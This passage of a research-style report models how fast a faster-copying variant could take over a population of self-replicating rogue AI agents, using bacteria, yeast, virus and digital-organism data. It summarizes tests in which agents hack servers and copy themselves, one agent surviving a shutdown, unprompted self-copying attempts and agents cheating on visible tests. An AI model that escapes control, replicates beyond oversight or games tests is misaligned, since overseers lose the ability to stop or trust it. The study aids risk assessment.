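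Unlike a constant origin rate, this kind of spread makes a resident more likely to convert when more variant agents are around it. These conversions add to the variant's growth rate, as in the bacterial model of Billiard and colleagues. A measured rise in a behavior's share therefore isn't enough to show that its carriers copy themselves faster.

The experiments also show how much an origin rate can vary. In the first round of the team experiment, 33 percent of agents cheated before they had any teammate's work to read. Vaid traced this largely to one sentence, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. The rate also depended on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

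Most of this cheating would not have lasted as an inherited difference. When a fresh agent took over with only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, it cheated on a new problem 39 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when the first agent had seen no cheat. In the 256-agent networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

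## Takeovers measured in microbes, viruses and digital organisms

Biologists can test the formula on bacteria by measuring a variant's advantage in one experiment and watching its takeover in another. The best-known experiment began in 1988, when Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. By 2023 they had reached 75,000 generations. The early rise of a strong variant roughly fits the theory, but the end of a takeover often takes far longer than predicted, and many variants that spread well at first never take over completely.

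### Lenski's bacteria

Each day a researcher moves a hundredth of every culture into fresh medium, where about 5 million cells multiply to about 500 million before the glucose runs out. This hundredfold increase takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings, which the experimenters count as generations. They also freeze samples so they can revive old bacteria and let them compete against their descendants. The ratio of the two growth rates measures the descendants' advantage, so the experimenters don't have to observe a takeover.

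In *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* (2023), Lenski explains that the experiment was designed to keep a variant's advantage constant. A single sugar limits growth, and the cells stay sparse so that waste products don't build up and feed variants that specialize in them. The bacteria also don't exchange genes. AI agents would live in a much messier environment, so if the formula fails in this experiment, that is reason to doubt it for agents, but its success here is only weak evidence that it would work for them.

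When a population grows a hundredfold every day, geneticists use an effective population size for N, the size of a constant population in which chance would matter equally. Multiplying the 5 million cells at the start of each day by the day's 6.6 generations gives an effective size of about 33 million. With s = 0.10, the takeover time, (2/s) ln N, is 346 generations.

That figure is too low, because "10 percent" in this experiment means a growth rate 10 percent higher than the resident's, the mix-up that Chevin warned against. Since a generation here is one doubling,

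r = 0.10 × ln 2 ≈ 0.069 per generation

and the takeover lasts 2 ln(33 million)/0.0693, or about 500 generations. That is 75 days. Allowing for the head start of variants that survive their first few days lowers it to roughly 460 generations. Barrick, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Genome evolution and adaptation in a long-term experiment with Escherichia coli*, avoid the problem by counting in doublings throughout. Their formula for the time to reach half the population, log₂(0.5N)/s, gives 240 generations for the same inputs, close to half of 500.

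### Timing the early takeovers

Lenski and Travisano (1995), in *Dynamics of Adaptation and Diversification*, measured one population's average fitness every 100 generations for its first 2,000 generations. After an initial delay, average fitness rose in three steps. They explain that a variant barely affects the average until it is common, so the average looks flat for most of the takeover. They also write that a variant takes as long to go from one in 10 million to one in a million as from 10 to 90 percent. If the ratio of the variant to the rest of the population grows at a constant rate, the second stretch takes nearly twice as long, but their explanation of the steps still holds.

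Across the 12 populations, the fitness measurements suggested an average of 3.7 takeovers in those 2,000 generations, or one every 540. This interval isn't directly comparable with the predicted 500, because it includes the wait for a new variant as well as its spread, and because takeovers can overlap. Lenski reports that sequencing later found about 7.5 mutations per population over the same period. Somebody who monitored only the average copying rate of a population of agents could undercount takeovers in the same way.

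In *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick (2015) tracked 42 mutations in one population, using samples frozen every 500 generations up to generation 20,000. Their method could reliably detect a mutation only when its share was well above 1 percent, and by then a new mutation had already increased at least 50,000-fold.

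With a 10 percent advantage, the odds grow tenfold every 33 generations. Going from 1:100 to 100:1 takes about 130 generations, compared with about 1,300 for a 1 percent advantage. Most of the individual mutations that researchers have tested confer an advantage of between 1 and 10 percent. Apart from a long competition between generations 5,000 and 15,000, most successful mutations took over within a few thousand generations, which Maddamsetti and colleagues regard as no faster than expected. The agreement is loose because samples were taken 500 generations apart, and the 130 generations in which a fast takeover is visible can fall between two of them.

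A constant growth advantage clearly fails to explain one takeover. A lineage with a mutation in the gene *ybaL* was undetectable at generation 2,000 and made up the vast majority by generation 2,500. If it went from 1 percent to 90 percent in that time, its growth rate must have been at least 2 percent higher than its competitors'. At that constant advantage, it should have needed at most another 180 generations to go from 90 to 99 percent, but its competitors remained at low frequency until about generation 5,000.

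Maddamsetti and colleagues offer two explanations. The remaining residents may have carried a beneficial mutation of their own, so *ybaL* was no longer competing against the type it had beaten so easily. Or the minority may have had an advantage when rare, for instance because it could feed on something the majority excreted. In either case, a forecast based on the early slope would have been wrong about the final outcome.

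The prediction seems to fit better when the advantage is weaker. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* cites an *E. coli* experiment in which bacteria that lost the ability to use the sugar ribose gained an advantage of about 1.4 percent and reached 97 to 100 percent of the population within 2,000 generations. If 1.4 percent is again a difference in growth rate and N is 33 million, the deterministic calculation gives about 2,140 generations from one cell to 97 percent. Correcting for chance reduces that to about 1,800.

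The match may be partly luck, because the calculation leaves out two effects that could have sped up the takeover. All 12 of Lenski's populations lost the ability to use ribose, which suggests that the mutation arises easily, and a takeover is faster when the mutation arises repeatedly. Mutations with much larger advantages were also spreading at the time, and the ribose mutation would have spread faster in cells that also had one of them.

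### A fixed improvement that loses value

The advantage can shrink even when the variant's improvement stays the same. González Casanova, Kurt and colleagues (2015), in *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment*, point out that faster bacteria use up the day's glucose sooner, which leaves less time for a difference in speed to matter. If the residents grow at rate g and a mutation adds a fixed amount ρ to that rate, growth stops after a time of about ln(100)/g, and the variant's advantage per day is

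ρ × ln(100) / g

Once the residents grow 50 percent faster than their ancestors, the same addition to growth rate gives a variant only two-thirds the relative advantage, so its takeover takes one and a half times as many days.

In Lenski's populations, fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. The model reproduces this slowdown without assuming that later mutations are intrinsically weaker, although González Casanova and colleagues say that other causes surely contribute too. The same slowdown could occur among agents that compete each day for a fixed amount of free computing time. If the free machines filled up by noon instead of by evening, a shortcut that saves a minute per copy would give a smaller daily advantage.

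### When rivals spread at the same time

Clonal interference is competition between advantageous variants that are spreading at the same time. In an asexual population, two useful mutations that arise in different cells can't come together in one descendant, so the lineages carrying them compete. Gerrish and Lenski developed a theory of this in 1998 with the *E. coli* experiment in mind.

Suppose variant A, with a log advantage of 0.05, starts as one agent among a million. Without a competing variant, it becomes the majority after 276 generations. But if variant B, with a log advantage of 0.10, appears in a resident agent at generation 100 and also escapes early extinction, B becomes as common as the residents at generation 238. At that point A peaks at about 7 percent of the population, then declines because the average agent copies itself faster than A does.

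If B appears at generation 200 instead, A climbs to about 92 percent before B replaces it. So a variant can nearly take over and still lose, even though its own copying ability hasn't changed.

In the *E. coli* population, a mutation in *fabR* spread during the first 1,000 generations, fell steeply over the next 500 and then vanished. Five more lineages rose and fell between generations 1,000 and 2,500, three of them with different mutations in the gene *pykF*. Those three mutations were almost certainly beneficial, since all 12 populations eventually acquired a *pykF* mutation, but the lineages carrying them lost to fitter ones.

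A rough calculation gives the number of rivals to expect. Let U be the rate at which residents produce advantageous variants of any kind (as opposed to u, the rate for one particular variant). New variants that will survive appear at a rate of about 2NUs per generation, and the first one takes about (1/s) ln N generations to become the majority. Multiplying the two gives

expected rivals ≈ 2NU ln N

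The advantage s cancels, as it did for repeated origins of a single variant, but only if all variants have the same s. If the others have a 10 percent advantage, a variant with a 1 percent advantage takes ten times as long to spread as they do and competes with ten times as many rivals.

Estimates of U for bacteria range from one in 10 million to one in 10,000, according to Park and colleagues. Even the lowest estimate leaves little hope of an undisturbed takeover in a large population:

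| Population size | Expected rivals if U is one in 10 million |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 2.8 |
| 33 million | 114 |

Beneficial mutations turned out to be abundant even in a fairly small population, which Lenski had thought might keep takeovers separate and easy to recognize.

Interference also reduces how much a larger population speeds up improvement. Without interference, a population ten times as large would produce successful variants ten times as often and improve ten times as fast. Park and colleagues report that in large asexual populations, the speed of improvement grows only as ln N, where N is the population size. By that rule, going from 1 million to 10 million individuals raises the speed by about a sixth.

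Competition between faster copiers doesn't protect the original residents. In the example where B appears at generation 100, the residents lose their majority about 40 generations sooner than they would to A alone. A forecast about agents should specify whether it concerns one particular variant or faster copiers in general, because rivals can delay or stop a takeover by one variant while speeding up the takeover by faster copiers as a group.

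### Tracking the losers in yeast

Most losing variants stay too rare for ordinary sequencing to find. In 2015, Levy, Blundell and colleagues tracked about 500,000 yeast lineages at once using DNA barcodes, short inherited tags that let researchers count each tagged cell's descendants. Many beneficial lineages competed, and most never rose above extremely low frequencies.

Variants can still decline or die out after becoming common. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* describes three yeast experiments in which researchers repeatedly sequenced whole populations. Of the roughly 117 mutations that became common enough for them to detect, 74 declined after reaching a peak, and 42 of those were extinct by the end.

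The sequencing also shows how hard it is to tell which mutation drives a takeover. Of the mutations above 10 percent frequency that the researchers checked, 91 percent shared a cell with at least one other. In an example from Maddamsetti and colleagues, a mutation that gives a 5 percent advantage arises, and 132 generations later a second mutation with the same advantage arises in a descendant. After another 264 generations, cells with both mutations outnumber cells with only the first by about 100 to 1. If mutations below 1 percent frequency can't be detected, the two seem to have spread together. A third mutation that has no effect could also have spread with them.

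Barcoding would be easy to use with agents in a sealed test. Each starting agent would get a random tag and pass it to its copies, and counting tags would reveal a fast-copying lineage before anyone knew why it was fast. The tags would miss instructions that spread between lineages, because a resident agent that adopted the variant's instructions would keep its old tag. Yeast experiments can't test this kind of spread, and the rates at which variants arise in yeast don't indicate how often agents would rewrite themselves.

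### Types that refuse to disappear

The competition in Lenski's population began around generation 5,000 with a mutation in the gene *rpsA*. The lineage carrying this mutation was in the majority by generation 8,000, crashed and recovered between about 11,000 and 13,000, and died out by 15,000. A competing lineage coexisted with it for more than 6,000 generations.

To find out why, Maddamsetti and colleagues revived bacteria from both lineages and mixed them at ratios of 1:9, 1:1 and 9:1, with 12 repeats of each. The contests confirmed that one type competed better when it was rare. The coexistence ended only after the eventual winner had collected more beneficial mutations. In another of the 12 populations, two lineages have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations.

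The 2025 study *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* suggests that these cases are not odd exceptions. Researchers put five common early mutations from Lenski's experiment into the ancestral strain, singly and in pairs, and used red and yellow fluorescent proteins to count the competitors. Biologists had considered these mutations beneficial under all conditions in the experiment, but the mutations' advantages changed with their share of the population.

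Lenski reasonably argues that such effects are typically small compared with the total improvement since the ancestor, so researchers can usually ignore them when studying fitness over long periods. The effects can still matter for takeover times, which depend on the much smaller difference between two types competing now. If an advantage falls from 3 percent to 1 percent as a variant spreads, the change is tiny beside a 50 percent improvement over the ancestor, but it slows the second half of the takeover by up to a factor of three.

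### A coronavirus variant

A virus spreading through hosts that nobody assigns to it resembles agents spreading across other people's computers more closely than microbes in a shaken flask do. In the United States, the Omicron variant of the coronavirus rose from roughly 1 percent of infections in early December 2021 to roughly 99 percent by mid-January 2022, displacing the Delta variant in about six weeks. Going from 1 to 99 percent takes 9.2/r, so 42 days implies an r of 0.22 per day, meaning the ratio of Omicron to other infections doubled about every three days.

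This description is consistent, but it isn't a test, because r comes from the same six weeks it is supposed to explain. A proper test would be to estimate r from the first week or two, or from how readily infected people passed on each variant, and then predict the rest.

Immunity makes such a prediction difficult. Much of Omicron's advantage came from infecting people who were better protected against Delta by vaccination or earlier infection. Its r therefore depended on how many such people there were, so an r measured in one country may not hold in another. It could also change over time as Omicron infections produced new immunity. Similarly, if an agent variant could get past a common security patch, its advantage would depend on how many machines had the patch.

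Imported cases speed up a variant's rise most when the variant is still rare. Suppose travelers bring in one variant infection per day for every thousand Delta infections in the country. When the variant's odds are 1 to 100, this adds 0.10 per day to the slope of the log odds, but when the two variants are equally common, it adds only 0.001. A forecaster who used the early slope as r would predict too fast a takeover. Copies arriving from another network would have the same effect on a count of agents in one company's data center.

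### Programs that copy themselves

Avida is a research platform in which small computer programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processor time. Programs that perform certain logic operations get more of that time and so leave more copies. The Avida experiment is the only one here whose replicators are software.

*The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* measured how common each of nine operations was after populations of programs had evolved. Under the standard settings, no operation spread to the whole population, despite very large bonuses for performing them. The operations that evolved were present in an average of 84.5 percent of programs at the end. The researchers suspected this was because copying errors, which occurred at a rate of 0.85 per program per generation, kept destroying working operations. When they reduced the rate to 0.5 in 30 more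 experiments, the average rose to 90.0 percent.

This fits the calculation for variants that turn back, where a variant's share levels off at 1 − v/s. If the rate of loss v is proportional to the error rate, the shortfall of 15.5 points should shrink to 15.5 × 0.5/0.85, or 9.1 points, which predicts a final share of 90.9 percent. The match is partly luck, because the final shares varied by about 14 points around their averages, and some operations may have appeared late and still been spreading when the experiment stopped.

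A variant's final share of the population shows how far its takeover went, but not how long it took. To time a takeover in Avida, researchers would need to record the variant's share from its first copy onward and measure its advantage in separate contests. They could run the same protocol on self-replicating AI agents.

The 84.5 percent figure doesn't carry over to agents. At an error rate of 0.85 per program, only about 43 percent of copies are exact if errors occur independently. An agent that copies files and checks them makes almost no errors, so a faster-copying variant would come much closer to a complete takeover, unless the agents often rewrote their own instructions.

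## What tests and incidents show about copying AI agents

To calculate a takeover time for AI agents, a forecaster needs to know how many agents there are, how long a copying attempt takes, how often it succeeds, how quickly agents disappear, and how much better the variant does because of something its copies inherit (s). Researchers have measured how long copying takes and how often it succeeds in simplified tests, and two events in 2026 give an idea of how many agents can run at once. There is almost no data on how quickly agents disappear, and nobody has measured s among copying AI agents.

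### From separate skills to working copies

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which tests skills that an agent would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power and installing a model on a new machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A 7 percent chance of success per try is enough to meet that standard.

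RepliBench also scores each skill separately, so a model can do well without producing a copy. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were good at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and to keep access to the machine it ran on. AISI adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could copy itself, or that it would try to.

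A takeover calculation requires the success rate of the whole copying process, which Air and colleagues at Palisade Research measured in May 2026. They told agents to gain control of a test server and install a working copy of a language model on it. Each server had one deliberate weakness that was easy to exploit, and no defenses. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model making the copy | Model it copied | Successful runs | Success rate |
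|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
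| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 | 81% |

The Qwen models could copy their own weights, which are free to download. The GPT and Claude models run on their makers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. The 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore can't be used as a copying rate for a takeover, because the new server runs Qwen, which succeeds far less often. The figures do show fast improvement, since only nine months separate Claude Opus 4 from Opus 4.6. Newer models would probably do better.

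These rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs. Counting those refusals, only 7 percent of its runs produced a working copy. For a takeover, a refusal counts as a failure, because an agent that refuses leaves no copies. The same model never refused in 114 runs against a second server but refused in 327 of 421 runs at the next stage, so willingness can vary a great deal even with identical weights. If part of that variation came from the wording of instructions that agents pass on to their copies, that part would be inherited.

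Models also differ in whether they try to copy themselves without a direct order. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Air and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 agents in realistic work settings and reported that over half tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

The success rate also depends on where an attempt begins. Qwen3.6-27B gained control of the server in 28 runs and produced a working copy in 16 of them, or 57 percent. In an earlier study that gave agents direct access to the target, an older Qwen model succeeded 70 percent of the time. Both rates exclude the step of gaining control, so neither should be used in place of the 33 percent rate, which includes it. Even the 33 percent rate excludes the search for a suitable machine.

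### Time per copy and successive copies

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in Air and colleagues' tests. In the longest chain without human intervention after the first prompt, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland, then to India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes each. The researchers stopped the chain while the last copy was still working.

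A single chain shows that successive copying is possible but can't give a success rate, so Air and colleagues saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and started many new runs from them. The first copying stage had succeeded in 19 percent of runs, the second succeeded in 10 of 114 (9 percent), and the third in 6 of 94 (6 percent). There were again no refusals in the second and third stages. The servers differed between stages, so the decline doesn't prove that the copies had become worse at copying.

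If each agent made only one attempt, these rates would produce three successive copies about once in 900 tries. A population could survive at these rates only if its agents lasted long enough to make many attempts. At 19 percent per attempt, an agent needs about five attempts on average to leave one copy.

Fifty-four minutes is also too short for a realistic generation because the agents had a known target server. Air and colleagues expect finding reachable machines with suitable processors to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a spreading population. The researchers released one agent into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it and its copies run for seven days. Every machine had at least one deliberate weakness, and nobody defended the network.

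Over 15 such runs, the agents installed copies on an average of 20.4 machines. The longest line of descent in each run averaged 5.1 generations, and two runs reached a seventh generation. Dividing seven days by 5.1 gives about 33 hours per generation in those lines of descent, roughly 37 times the 54 minutes in the chain. This estimate is rough because the longest lines are not typical and the last copy may have appeared well before the week ended.

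Once an agent controlled a machine, it started a copy there 88 percent of the time, using purpose-built tools. But the copies in the main runs ran their language model on a shared pool of processors. In a separate trial on machines with their own processors, 22 of 32 attempts (69 percent) produced an agent with its own working model. An agent that depends on a model running elsewhere stops working if that model is shut down, so a count of running copies can overstate how many could survive independently.

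The number of copies rose almost in a straight line at first, then levelled off as easy machines ran out. If every new agent had added further agents at the same rate, growth would have accelerated. The log-odds calculation works without accelerating growth, but it needs separate counts of two types, and Guan and colleagues released only one type.

Copying on cheap devices could be slower. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic of models that might spread between devices such as television boxes. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole copying process in simplified tests. Models with up to 30 billion parameters completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Zhou and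 Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 and say that a population of them might take days to double.

The tests were easier than real conditions because Anthropic had removed some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that critics also say the experiments do not show self-replication, because the controlling model ran elsewhere. The doubling time is an expectation, and even a measured one would give only the growth rate of the whole population. A takeover depends on the difference in growth rate between two types within that population.

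### How many agents can run at once

During a capability evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Lo and Zhao cite both as signs of how AI systems are developing. The mathematics run was authorized, and the number of agents was known. Nobody has shown that the agents in either group were reproducing and under selection.

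The counts may not be comparable with N. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count an AI system as a member of a population only if it is running and can help add more members. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one member if they act as a single system. By that standard, 10,000 agents working on a mathematics problem could count as far fewer than 10,000 members, or as none if they could not add agents.

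A rough count of the agents is enough to estimate takeover time, because by the simple formula a takeover among 10,000 agents takes only about 40 percent longer than one among 700.

### From success rates to a growth advantage

Crawley and Tanaka also provide a way to turn copying tests into growth rates. In their model for independent agents, q is the probability that one agent's attempt succeeds, and κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average number of agents that a success adds. An attempt lasts for a time τ (tau), during which a fraction μ (mu) of the agents disappear. N agents therefore add κqN agents during that time and lose μN, which gives

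τ × dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Dividing both sides by τN gives the growth rate, (κq − μ)/τ. If each success adds one agent and 30 percent of agents disappear during an attempt, the population grows only if more than 30 percent of attempts succeed. The population's size does not matter, because doubling N doubles both the additions and the losses.

The same equation works for a variant and a resident type side by side. Let their success rates be q_v and q_r, and let everything else be equal. Subtracting one growth rate from the other gives

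r = (κq_v − μ)/τ − (κq_r − μ)/τ = κ(q_v − q_r)/τ

The loss rate has disappeared. Suppose that 33 percent of a variant's attempts succeed, compared with 30 percent of the resident type's, that each success adds one agent, and that an attempt takes 12 hours. Then

r = (0.33 − 0.30) / 0.5 day = 0.06 per day

These are assumed values. The 33 percent happens to match one of the measured rates, but no test has compared a variant at that rate with a resident type at 30 percent.

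| Agents lost per 12-hour attempt | Resident growth per day | Variant growth per day | Difference, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.40 | +0.46 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 0 | +0.06 | 0.06 |
| 32% | −0.04 | +0.02 | 0.06 |
| 40% | −0.20 | −0.14 | 0.06 |

The variant gains on the residents at the same rate whether the total number of agents rises or falls, as in the populations described earlier. At a loss of 32 percent, defenders would see the total fall at first, then rise as the variant became common.

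Unequal losses do affect r, as with the earlier variant that defenders had more trouble finding. If both types succeeded equally often, but 27 percent of variant agents and 30 percent of residents disappeared per attempt, r would again be 0.06 per day.

In the population that loses 30 percent of its residents every 12 hours and replaces them exactly, an average resident lasts 40 hours and leaves one copy. A variant agent lasts just as long but makes 0.33 copies every 12 hours instead of 0.30, so it leaves 1.1 copies. Its advantage per generation, s, is therefore 0.10, with a generation of 40 hours.

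The calculation changes if scarce machines stop the growth. Suppose only 10 percent of agents disappear per attempt, but machines are so scarce that a success adds only a third of an agent on average. The population is again stable, and s is still 0.10 because the variant still leaves 1.1 copies for each one that a resident leaves. But agents now last five days and r falls to 0.02 per day, so the takeover would take three times as many days with the same difference in success rates. An equal loss rate cancels out only when the number of agents added per success stays the same.

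Crawley and Tanaka's equation also assumes that additions and losses happen continuously. If every attempt lasted exactly 12 hours and no agents disappeared, the variant would multiply by 1.33 every half day and the residents by 1.30. The variant's advantage would be 2 × ln(1.33/1.30), or about 0.046 per day instead of 0.06. Differences in copying intervals can also be converted to r, as with the agents that doubled every 20 or 24 hours.

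### When agents work together

Agents that share information may succeed more often in a larger group. Crawley and Tanaka's second model has the whole population work on one joint attempt, with a success probability p(N) that rises with N. A success adds κ agents for each existing one, so the growth rate becomes

(κp(N) − μ)/τ

They treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one step deeper multiplies the number of paths, and therefore the work, by a fixed factor. Each further step also turns the same fraction of the remaining failures into successes. If N agents divide the search efficiently, they do N times as much useful work as one, and the two assumptions lead to

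p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success probability measured in a group of N_ref agents. The exponent β (beta) measures the gain from collaboration, so doubling the group's size multiplies its probability of failure by 2^(−β).

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, the population needs a 20 percent success rate to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the population cuts the probability of failure by only 2.4 percent, but the success rate still reaches 20 percent at about 463 agents. Smaller populations shrink and larger ones grow, even though their agents are equally capable. Ecologists call this threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

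It is unknown whether real agents have such a threshold. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and say that nobody has the data to tell whether current populations are near one. OpenAI has published results for groups of up to 16 agents on cybersecurity tasks, though it has run 10,000 on mathematics. Guan and colleagues' agents shared their findings, but their network of 33 machines was too small to reveal a threshold in the hundreds.

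The effect of collaboration on a takeover depends on who works with whom. If variant and resident agents join the same attempts and benefit equally, p(N) is the same for both and cancels out of r. Population size then affects how fast both grow, but doesn't increase the variant's share. If the variant adds more agents after each success, r rises with p(N), so the same inherited difference gives it a larger advantage in a large population.

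A variant whose agents can cooperate only with each other would do much worse. In the example above, a group of 16 variant agents would succeed 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for 10,000 residents, and even a considerable improvement in individual skill might not close that gap. Crawley and Tanaka do not model competing types, but their formula implies that such a variant could fail while rare but win if it somehow became common. The usual takeover formula instead assumes that the variant has an advantage from the first copy onward.

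### Losses and inherited differences

Neither Air and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues included active defenders, so their tests don't show how quickly agents would realistically be lost. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 security report in which the median time to detect an intrusion was ten days. If agents disappeared at a constant rate and half were gone after ten days, about 3.4 percent would disappear during each 12-hour attempt. But the report concerns ordinary intrusions, and copying agents might be easier to notice because copying a model can involve a large transfer, about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Hintze also expects covert spread to be easy to detect, because current large models need so much computing power.

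Even an accurate average loss rate would leave s unknown, because s depends on differences between types. The closest comparison is between Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeded in 33 percent of runs, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded in 19 percent. Both copied themselves, so their copies inherited whatever caused the difference. But they used different hardware and agent software, and a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in nine if they were equally good. A variant would also normally begin with a small change, which is unlikely to turn one of these models into the other.

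Smaller differences would be much harder to detect. Researchers would need about 3,800 attempts of each type to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 33 percent success rate from a 30 percent one at the usual 5 percent significance level. Air and colleagues ran just over 1,000 experiments, spread across many models and conditions.

Useful differences might come from agents editing their own code. Guan and colleagues saw agents do this after failed copying attempts, although nobody had told them to improve it. In some cases a parent edited a copy that would not start, and the copy then worked. This evidence is anecdotal. The researchers did not measure how often such changes arose or whether later copies kept them and did better as a result, so the origin rate u is as uncertain as s.

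In one run that Guan and colleagues excluded from their results, the researchers had included some information by mistake. Agents found it and shared it with the rest of the population, and copying sped up sharply. The researchers stopped the agents at 80 hours but missed one, which still had the information, and the population grew again. Useful information can evidently raise the growth rate and survive a near-extinction. But because all the agents received it, it gave no lineage an advantage.

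Selection is easier to study when researchers control reproduction. Selection improved Hintze's very small replicating language models, but a test environment ran the training of each new generation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) applies selection to agents that are not told the rules of their market, and includes a neutral condition without selection. This comparison is needed because language models may consistently rewrite instructions in one direction, which can look like adaptation even when no version leaves more copies than another.

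Researchers could measure s directly by tagging agents of both types in a sealed network, as biologists did with barcoded yeast. At r = 0.06 per day, the ratio of faster to slower copiers would grow about sixfold in 30 days. They could also run several networks with the two tags on identical agents to measure how much of such a change could be due to chance.

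## Calculated takeover times for rogue AI populations

Nobody has measured s among copying agents, so the table shows takeover times for assumed values of s. The populations consist of rogue agents, meaning agents that copy themselves without human oversight. Each takeover time is calculated as 2 ln(N−1)/ln(1+s) and assumes that the variant survives its early phase. The bottom row gives the chance of surviving that phase if copy numbers follow a Poisson distribution.

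| Population size N | s = 0.01 | s = 0.05 | s = 0.10 | s = 0.50 | s = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,388 | 283 | 145 | 34 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1,851 | 378 | 193 | 45 | 27 |
| 100,000 | 2,314 | 472 | 242 | 57 | 33 |
| 1 million | 2,777 | 566 | 290 | 68 | 40 |
| 100 million | 3,703 | 755 | 387 | 91 | 53 |
| Chance of surviving | 2% | 9% | 18% | 58% | 80% |

Raising the advantage from 1 to 100 percent cuts the takeover time by a factor of 70, while going from a thousand agents to a hundred million less than triples it. The top left entry is the least reliable, because chance matters most when both the population and the advantage are small.

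### From generations to days

| Population and advantage | Generations | If each lasts an hour | A day | A month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents, 1% | 1,388 | 58 days | 3.8 years | 116 years |
| 10,000 agents, 5% | 378 | 16 days | 1 year | 31 years |
| 100,000 agents, 10% | 242 | 10 days | 8 months | 20 years |
| 1 million agents, 100% | 40 | 40 hours | 40 days | 3.3 years |
| 100 million agents, 1% | 3,703 | 154 days | 10 years | 309 years |

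In the tests by Air and colleagues, agents that already had a target took about an hour to make one copy. The worm experiment by Guan and colleagues took roughly 33 hours per generation, which is closer to the one-day column. A month might suit agents that have to earn the money for another server before they can copy themselves.

Copying on cheap household devices would probably take longer than a day. According to The Dispute Index, Anthropic's researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, and it produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. If an agent had to write 100,000 tokens to copy itself, which is only a guess, each copy would take about three days. A variant with a 10 percent advantage would then need two years to take over a population of 100,000 agents. Since each agent occupies 15 boxes, a million infected boxes would give a population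 size (N) of only about 67,000.

A population can grow much faster than its make-up changes. If rogue agents doubled every three days, they could go from one to 100,000 in about 50 days. Over those 17 or so generations, the ratio of a variant with a 10 percent advantage to the other agents would grow only about fivefold.

### A thousand agents with a 1 percent advantage

Suppose 1,000 agents are running on neglected machines, and one of them gains a change that makes it leave 1 percent more surviving copies. The basic estimate is

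2 × 6.907 / 0.00995 ≈ 1,388 generations

With a generation of one day, that is nearly four years.

Chance cuts the estimate by about half. Here 2Ns is 20, so the corrected mean is

(2/0.01) × (ln 20 + 0.577) ≈ 715 generations

with a standard deviation of roughly 180. Only about one such variant in 51 succeeds, and the 715 generations don't include the wait for that one. If the change arose somewhere in the population once every 100 generations, the average wait would be about 5,000 generations, or 14 years. The takeover would be the short part.

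One in 1,000 changes that make no difference to copying takes over by luck, so these changes would cause about as many takeovers as the helpful one if they arose 20 times as often.

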